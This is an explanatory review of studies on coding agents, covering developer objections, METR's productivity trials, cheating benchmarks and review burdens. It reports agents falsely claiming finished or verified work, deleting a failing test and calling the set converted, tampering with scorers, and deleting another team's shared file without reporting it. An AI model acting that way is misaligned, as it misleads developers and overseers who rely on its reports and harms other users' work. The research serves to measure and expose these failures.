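Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages from users in these disputes, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. False claims may account for only part of the difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent reports the problem honestly.

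### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including most of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

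Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. This is the same "are you sure?" problem, except that the agent said it had run a check.

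In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and in just 11 did the agent do damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the agents are safe. The damage stayed small partly because developers did the work of watching the agents and stepping in.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. Objections to inaccurate reports may still have become less frequent. For example, if developers object in 10 of every 100 messages and a fifth of those objections concern inaccurate reports, there are two such objections per 100 messages. If total objections fall to 6 and the share rises to a quarter, the number drops to 1.5.

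The rise in misreporting's share of episodes is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, so part of the rise may come from the change in tools. Tang and colleagues suggest that the rise may also occur because training rewards code that passes tests more readily than it rewards honest reports, but their data can't test this explanation.

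In the same study, developers had to correct the agent explicitly in 91.49% of visible resolutions, but only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. In the rest, the conversation moved on or stopped without showing whether anyone had fixed the problem. The method also favors a high figure because an episode entered the data only if a developer objected, which left out most mistakes that agents caught themselves. The result does show that once a developer had found a problem, agents rarely fixed it without being told to.

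A record of objections leaves out developers who quietly fix the code themselves or throw it away, and those who never notice the problem. Tang and colleagues cite an estimate from the SWE-chat researchers that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the versions developers saved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, a version of the dataset for comparing AI systems, marks an agent's answer as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back, so a developer who believes a false report and moves on to the next task counts as satisfied.

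The people in these datasets had also agreed to publish their sessions, and they worked on public projects. Companies with private code may have different problems. Difficult work may also produce more false reports. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) suggests that such problems are both more common and more visible when agents are given hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, as its writer's agents often are.

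### Edits nobody needed

A false report leads people to check too little. Agents can also give people more to check by changing code that was already fine. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied this in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Refactoring has no natural end, so an agent has to judge when to stop.

The researchers took 50 short reference programs and 10 student projects with high grades. A simulated developer asked an agent to refactor each one ten times, without saying what to change or why. They repeated this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for a total of 3,000 requests. The agents left the code alone in only 454 cases. On the short programs, agents rewrote an average of 8 to 31 times the original length before first declining, depending on the model. On the student projects, which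 were much longer, they rewrote an average of about half to nine-tenths of the original length.

At 31 times the original length, the changes to a 100-line program would total 3,100 lines. A reviewer might not have to read them all, because later edits replaced earlier ones and a developer might submit only the final version. But the programs also grew by a net average of about 35 named parts, such as methods and classes, which somebody would have to review and maintain. Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 to each short program and deleted about 7. Most of the improvement in standard measures of code quality followed the first request. Later rounds added code and made its parts more dependent on one another.

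Some agents kept editing after reporting that the work was complete. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 changed the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it also indicated that no change was needed. That figure may well be too high, because Jiang and colleagues identified such statements by searching for typical phrases. An agent could use the same phrases without contradicting itself if it made one last edit and then reported that the code was finished.

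The test was deliberately harsh. Few developers ask for the same thing ten times without giving a reason, and an agent that edits when asked is following instructions. Jiang and colleagues had novices in mind, people who direct an agent in ordinary language, don't read the code closely and can't tell when it is good enough. If such a person sends the result to a colleague, the colleague has to review changes that neither the person nor the agent had a good reason to make. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked for a concrete goal. Answering that question takes the developer much less time than reviewing another rewrite.

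### Cheating and misreporting

Developers now have newer models than those in these studies. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed date from January to April 2026, and nearly all responses with a known model came from the Claude family. A recent comparison covers a related problem, how often agents cheat.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies behavior as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. Misreporting means giving a false account of the work afterwards. An agent can do either without the other. The agent in the database repair, for example, did nothing forbidden, but its report was false.

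The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counts as cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the work or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and the rates for eight of them differ widely. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

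| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss. Models from the same company can also differ widely, as Google's three do, so a developer can't rely on the brand when deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

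Cheating can create work for people who never used the agent. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That team would have had to work out what had happened and rebuild the file.

The tracker scores what an agent does during a task, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that the agent's reports are accurate. Cheating and false reporting can occur together, though. When UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor way to find out.

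An agent can also weaken the check. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent updating a set of tests couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported the set as converted. The remaining tests could all pass, and a reviewer would learn of the problem only by noticing that a test was missing.

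## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers

A dispute with a coding agent takes up a developer's time, but we can't tell from the record of it whether the whole job would have gone faster without AI. That requires a comparison with similar work done without AI, which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made in a randomized trial in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, the same programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

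The trial tested AI tools that are now well out of date. It ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI features. METR (2026) believes developers were probably getting more out of AI by early 2026, although its later experiment couldn't reliably measure how much more.

### A coin flip for every task

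Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects. One worked on scikit-learn, a popular library for machine learning, and another on the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the sixteen had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Most projects had strict standards for new contributions.

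Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and if possible split up any likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether generative AI would be allowed on each task. Developers completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and 110 on which generative AI was not allowed.

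Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, the amount of work didn't depend on the tool. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can raise both without more work getting done, by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Others timed artificial tasks. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, AI cut the time needed to write a very basic web server by 56%, but the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code.

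Developers reported how long they worked on each task before submitting a pull request, and how long they spent revising it after review. They also recorded their screens for most tasks, so the researchers could check the reported hours and look for rule-breaking. In 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, the developer used it anyway, at least once apparently by accident. In 16.4% of labeled recordings where AI was allowed, the developer didn't prompt a model. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available, which may differ from the effect of using it on every task.

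### How the hours became 19%

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A result of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI, and 100% would mean that they took twice as long.

On raw averages, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer than the rest, well above the headline figure. Much of the difference between these figures arises because random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest, a gap that can easily arise by chance. If actual working time rose in proportion to the forecasts, the AI group's tasks would have taken about 9% longer even if AI had no effect. Adjusting for that reduces the 34% to about 22%.

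The researchers made this adjustment with a regression, which finds the formula that best fits the times of all 246 tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and the error ε covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. The regression finds the α, β and δ that make the errors as small as possible, and β compares tasks with the same forecast. Because of the logarithms, β describes a percentage change instead of a number of minutes, and S equals e^β − 1. A β of about 0.174 gives 1.19 − 1, or 19%. Logarithms also reduce the influence of a few very long tasks, which may explain the rest of the drop from 34%. The forecasts are a fair way to adjust for difficulty because developers made them before the coin flip, so its result couldn't affect them.

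The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with a slowdown too small to notice or one twice as large as the estimate. Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation in several ways to check whether the result depended on any single choice.

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Use the length of the screen recordings instead of reported hours | 25% (24% with reported hours on the same tasks) |
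| Assume an hour of later corrections for unreviewed work in one group and none in the other | 14% or 23%, depending on the group |
| Include only developers who used similar code editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Include only developers who left no assigned task unfinished | 21% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks with a different method of randomization | 20% |

The slowdown doesn't seem to depend on any of these choices. But every row uses data from the same 16 developers, so the table can't show whether others would also have been slower.

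### What developers believed

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% cut. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economics experts predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%, although the researchers had offered them money for accurate predictions. By these averages, a developer with a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would expect it to take 76 minutes with AI, actually need 119, and later believe it had taken 80.

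METR (2025) considers this gap better supported than the slowdown itself. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, but even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points from what the developers believed. METR considered making the gap its headline, but decided that the slowdown was a real effect it should report clearly. The computer scientist Recht (2025) is generally skeptical of measurement in quantitative social science, but he also concludes that even expert developers aren't great at predicting how long tasks will take, and that people are far too optimistic about AI's effect on productivity.

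Developers expected too much from AI overall, but they had some idea of which tasks suited it. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. AI also didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

At the end of the trial, each developer estimated the overall effect of AI as a single number. Nobody did the same task twice, so they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. Burckhardt, who works on stdlib, a large JavaScript library for numerical computing, writes in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he left the trial believing AI had made him 20% to 30% faster. He suggests that people vividly remember an agent building a working tool in seconds, but forget the time they spent auditing and correcting its subtle mistakes because that work comes in small,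 undramatic pieces.

Quentin Anthony, another participant, gave a similar explanation to Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity. He thinks people overestimate the gain because working through a long bug with AI is more fun than doing it alone, so they don't focus on the time it took. If Burckhardt and Anthony are right, developers who estimate how much time AI saved them are especially likely to leave out the time they spent checking its work.

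### Where the time went

To find out how AI changed the work, people watched screen recordings and labeled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. They labeled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the developers' total time. The researchers then dropped broken recordings, cases of cheating, and recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings, 44 from tasks that allowed AI.

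With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more of the time, with nothing happening on the screen.

Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time on the AI tasks, and waiting for it took about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, not counting three developers whose figures the researchers couldn't collect. They often spent time reading, testing or editing code before rejecting it. One "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote the solution himself. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, all said they had to modify some of it, and 56% said they often had to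 make major changes.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Review and cleaning take 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes, and waiting takes 4%, or about 5. The 19 extra minutes are the time AI added minus the time it saved. If AI saved 20 minutes of coding and searching, it must have added 39, made up of 11 for review and cleaning, 5 for waiting, and 23 for prompting, idling and anything else. If it saved 40 minutes, it must have added 59, and the slowdown would still be 19%.

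The slowdown therefore doesn't measure the verification burden. A tool that saved an hour of coding but added an hour of checking would cause no slowdown. In the example, checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. Without the 11 minutes of review and cleaning, the task would still have taken 108 minutes.

The 9% probably leaves out some of the checking. The labels separate reviewing AI output from running tests and trying out a solution by hand, even though a developer may have done either of those to check whether the AI's code worked. Someone watching a recording also can't always tell whether a developer staring at the screen is thinking about the AI's suggestion.

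These percentages come from a subset that may not represent the whole trial. The labelers started with shorter recordings, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review. The minutes calculated for the 119-minute task in the example are therefore only rough estimates.

The total time also leaves out the reviewer's time. If a developer waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on corrections, only the 20 minutes counted. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on these corrections with AI and 9 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also judged the pull requests similar in quality. But if reviewers took longer to check AI-written changes, as they did at the online shop, the 19% understates the extra time the projects spent.

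### Checking suggestions from an earlier tool

An older study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), found that checking took up much more of the time. It looked at the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code each time the programmer paused. Twenty-one programmers each worked on a task designed to take no more than 20 minutes, such as adding a feature to existing code. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labeled what they had been doing or thinking at each point.

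The programmers spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second at about 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything to do with Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took 51.5%.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, so that they could read the code with color highlighting or see what Copilot would suggest next. Counting the later checks raised the average verification time for these suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers went on to edit 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked first. A company that judges its tool by how many suggestions people accept will therefore count some code that nobody has checked yet.

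The Copilot figure of 34.3% and METR's 9% don't show that checking became quicker between 2022 and 2025. In the Copilot study, each programmer saw about 50 suggestions in a short session. Those programmers labeled their own thoughts, while METR's labelers had only the recordings. The Copilot tasks were also short exercises, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used the tool before. Mozannar and colleagues had no group working without Copilot, so they couldn't tell whether it saved more time than the checking took. Seventeen participants agreed that it had helped them finish faster, but METR's trial is a reason not to rely on that impression.

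### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not. The evidence on the other nine was unclear. They warn that this part of the analysis is speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too little data for firm conclusions.

One likely cause of the slowdown is overoptimism. Developers could have avoided it by ignoring AI whenever it didn't help, but they thought it was helping, so they may have used it too much. Anthony describes how hard it can be to stop. After spending 30 minutes trying to get usable code out of a model, a developer can either spend another 30 or give up on it and start from scratch. He recommends setting a time limit, such as ten minutes, after which you write the code yourself.

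The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of tasks and on those where they had little to look up. One participant said that agent mode could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of a project. But another, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

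Large, complex projects are harder for AI. Developers described agents making odd changes to unrelated code, which the developers then had to find and remove. One thought the AI had introduced as many errors as it fixed in a large reorganization of the code. Becker and colleagues suggest that AI did better in earlier experiments partly because participants were writing small new programs.

Low reliability, the fourth likely cause of the slowdown, is the one most directly linked to checking. A less reliable tool gives developers more output to reject or repair. In April 2025, before the results came out, the software company Well-Typed (2025) published an account in which two participants described this problem. One wrote that AI often produced code that looked plausible but followed the wrong idea, and he thought this was the biggest waste of time. He found it tempting to keep fixing the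 code even though the whole design was wrong. He also noticed that the AI readily agreed with whatever solution he proposed.

The fifth likely cause is unwritten knowledge. A long-serving developer may know that one odd line has to stay because old data depends on it. An agent without this information may delete the line, and the change will look reasonable to anyone else who lacks it. The experienced developer is best able to catch the mistake, but could often have made the right change in the first place.

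AI saved the Well-Typed participants time when the answers were easy to check. One needed to confirm that a certain kind of definition followed the same pattern throughout a large project. AI helped him write a script to collect the definitions, which he thought would otherwise have taken several hours, and ChatGPT then went through them one by one. He could quickly check its list, which included a few cases that were very hard to spot by eye.

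### Objections to the trial

The most important limit on the result is that all the developers were experts working on projects they knew. Becker and colleagues say that AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They don't claim that their participants represent most software developers.

Some critics thought the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. But those who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. Developers didn't clearly improve during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI than without it, so a lot of practice may help. But one person is weak evidence, and he may have become slower at working without AI.

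Anthony also got faster. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that AI cut his time by 38% and that he was one of four participants it sped up. He told Engineering Enablement that the other participants were solid developers, and that the result depends mainly on whether a task suits the model. His own figure is uncertain because the trial includes only ten tasks from the project he worked on, GPT-NeoX, a program for training language models. Five were done with AI and five without, so a couple of unusually hard or easy tasks could make a large difference.

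The choice of tasks could have affected the result in either direction. Burckhardt points out that developers with more AI experience may have picked tasks that suited it, which should have made the tools look better. Participants said their tasks were normal but smaller than usual. Short, clearly defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts, and Becker and colleagues can't tell which benefits more. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks on the list, but the result might have been different with larger ones.

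Some of the extra time may also have gone into extra work. On tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code doesn't necessarily accomplish more. A few developers said AI had led them to do more on a task. But these developers slowed down less than the others, so bigger tasks probably don't explain the slowdown.

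Sixteen people is a small sample. Burckhardt replies that each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill matter less than they would between two separate groups. He also calculates that such a result would be extremely unlikely if AI saved 40%. His calculation is a good argument against the experts' forecasts, but a weaker one for a slowdown of exactly 19%. A different 16 developers could have given quite a different average, because AI seems to help some people and slow down others. The confidence interval probably understates that uncertainty, because the regression treats the 246 tasks as independent, without accounting for similarities between tasks by the same developer.

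Being in a study may have changed how people worked. Several participants said they sometimes used AI when it wasn't productive because they were taking part, and Burckhardt admits he may have been overeager. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in slowdown between these participants and those who used AI normally. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably found it useful in some way, even if it didn't make them faster.

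Burckhardt's most important criticism is that recording his screen and timing a single task forced him to watch the agent work. On one task, the agent kept trying to write a rule for checking code style without making progress, and he could do nothing else while supervising it. Becker and colleagues did allow developers to work on several tasks at once, and some of them did so. After the trial, he switched to Claude Code, which he leaves running while he attends a meeting or reviews a colleague's code. He still has to check the result and sometimes throws it away, but he finds reviewing a finished proposal much less draining than watching an agent write it.

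## Time studies of programmers working with newer coding agents

When METR began a second experiment in August 2025, open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI probably saved the participants time, but that the data are too unreliable to show how much.

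The experiment had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, who contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 newcomers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR used the same design as before, randomly deciding for each task whether AI was allowed.

| Developers | Time with AI, compared with time without it | Confidence interval |
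|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the same developers in the second experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newcomers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR writes the last two results as "a speedup of -18%" and −4%. The figures are changes in time, so a minus sign means that the work went faster with AI. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* misreads the −4% as a slowdown that had shrunk. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, rightly objects to claims that the new data prove an 18% productivity boost. Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

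### Missing people and missing tasks

Random assignment makes a fair comparison only among the people and tasks included in the experiment. More developers than before told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One developer from the first trial was "torn" between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. Those who declined probably included many of the developers who expected the most from AI.

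METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks people stayed away mainly because their expectations of AI had risen, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The change from 19% more time to 18% less may therefore be partly due to which ten of the sixteen programmers came back.

Developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

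A study can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks they don't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six take 95 minutes each and four take 40, so her average falls to 73 minutes, a saving of 27%. But she dreads doing those four by hand, so she does them with AI outside the experiment and submits only the other six. The researchers then compare 95 minutes with 100 and measure a saving of 5%. That figure is correct for the six tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the researchers more confident in it.

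METR's data offer some support for this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI cut time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing tasks and developers, which raised the overall saving to 20%. That figure is closer to a high guess than a correction, because TFD deliberately chose values that would give a large effect and assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, so the share of missing tasks could be much smaller.

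After tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time for work without AI was too low, and the study underestimated how much time AI saved.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. She could report 15 minutes or 55. If the task would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI cut her time by 70% by the first count and slowed her down by 10% by the second. Neither figure includes any time she lost switching between the two jobs.

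Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others said they had begun to choose tasks that suited agents. Time saved on a task may therefore be a poor guide to the value of the work.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. This conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. Their forecasts in the first trial were far too optimistic but gave some idea of which tasks suited AI, and TFD's figures suggest the same. The missing tasks therefore probably lowered the estimate, though nobody knows by how much, and the errors in timing and quality could have raised or lowered it.

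### Earlier trials that found gains

METR's first result surprised people partly because earlier randomized trials had favored AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 21% to 56% in three of those trials. All three tested an earlier generation of tools, mostly autocomplete.

The 56% figure comes from a web-server exercise that Peng and colleagues ran, and the 21% figure comes from a trial by Paradis and colleagues at Google. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes the Google trial, in which 96 of the company's engineers worked on a complex task of the kind a large company might need. They had three AI features, including one that turned ordinary language into code.

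When all participants do the same assigned task, they can't hold back tasks that suit AI or make a task smaller. But researchers must choose a task that any participant can do, so they learn little about work that depends on years of experience with one project. In METR's first trial, that experience was one likely reason AI didn't help. An assigned task also ends when the program works, before a colleague reviews it or anyone maintains it.

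In three field experiments, Cui and colleagues gave some developers an AI assistant for their ordinary work and counted the pull requests each developer completed. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports a combined result of 26% more completed tasks across 4,867 developers. The gains were larger for recent hires, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). If the developers worked the same hours, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time on each one.

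A count of pull requests covers far more people than a timed exercise, and work that is closer to normal, but it leaves out the time colleagues spend on review and can rise just because developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR's design guards against splitting, but it works only if developers submit a representative selection of their tasks, and by late 2025 many no longer did.

### How far the tools have moved on

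METR also measures what AI can do without a person's help. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In March 2025, during METR's first trial, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

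The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

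The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to working with current agents. But a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean less checking. The 27-hour horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers, and by definition a model still fails about half the tasks of that length. Finding the failures may take people very little time if a program can test the answers, but someone who has to judge the work herself may have to review the equivalent of several days' programming to learn whether the model succeeded.

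Agents also do worse on work that is harder to score. METR's explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that performance dropped substantially when follow-up work scored results as a whole instead of with an algorithm. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

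METR has since tried measuring AI's benefit to people without asking anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast as the others.

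Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. Counting only active working time should also help account for agents that run while people do something else. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how either compares with working by hand. The task is also easy to check, since anyone can run the script and time it.

### A company that doubled its output

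Neither of METR's experiments timed the reviewers. A study by He and colleagues examined both writing and reviewing code at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

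The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers couldn't attribute the whole increase to it. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the developer's output has grown by 30% and theirs by 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives an estimated increase from AI of about 18%. The method assumes that without AI the developer would have followed the same trend as the colleagues.

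The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. The gain that built up with use is less certain because productive developers may use AI more, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Other ways of calculating the average effect of adoption gave estimates from 14% to 42%, and the lowest weren't statistically significant.

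Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that none of this shows how much the added code accomplished.

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped largely by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

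Pull requests with the company's label for AI-written work took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This includes any time a change sat waiting, so it doesn't show how many hours reviewers worked. They may have kept their hours down by reading less. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, but that measure misses faults that nobody has found or that developers fixed another way.

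The company was unusually well suited to AI, so its 46% is probably higher than most firms could expect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work items, which count only once the code is in use, didn't rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. Part of the time programmers saved was therefore lost before customers could benefit.

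The age of the code may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. The results from He and colleagues fit this idea. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. METR's second experiment fits less well. The newcomers worked on some newer and less mature projects, but their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers, though the intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

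Agents can still slow people down on specialized work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a day on which developers attempted six tasks, some with an agent and some without AI. Those with the agent took at least as long as those without on every task. On one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes. A validator found 25 violations in the solutions written with the agent and 11 in the others. With so few developers, differences in skill could explain much of this.

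### Less work, but demanding supervision

Developers may feel that coding agents reduce their workload and still find supervising them demanding. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. While 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

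Most people found it very demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written (59%), keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and cope with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. False reports were still common, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

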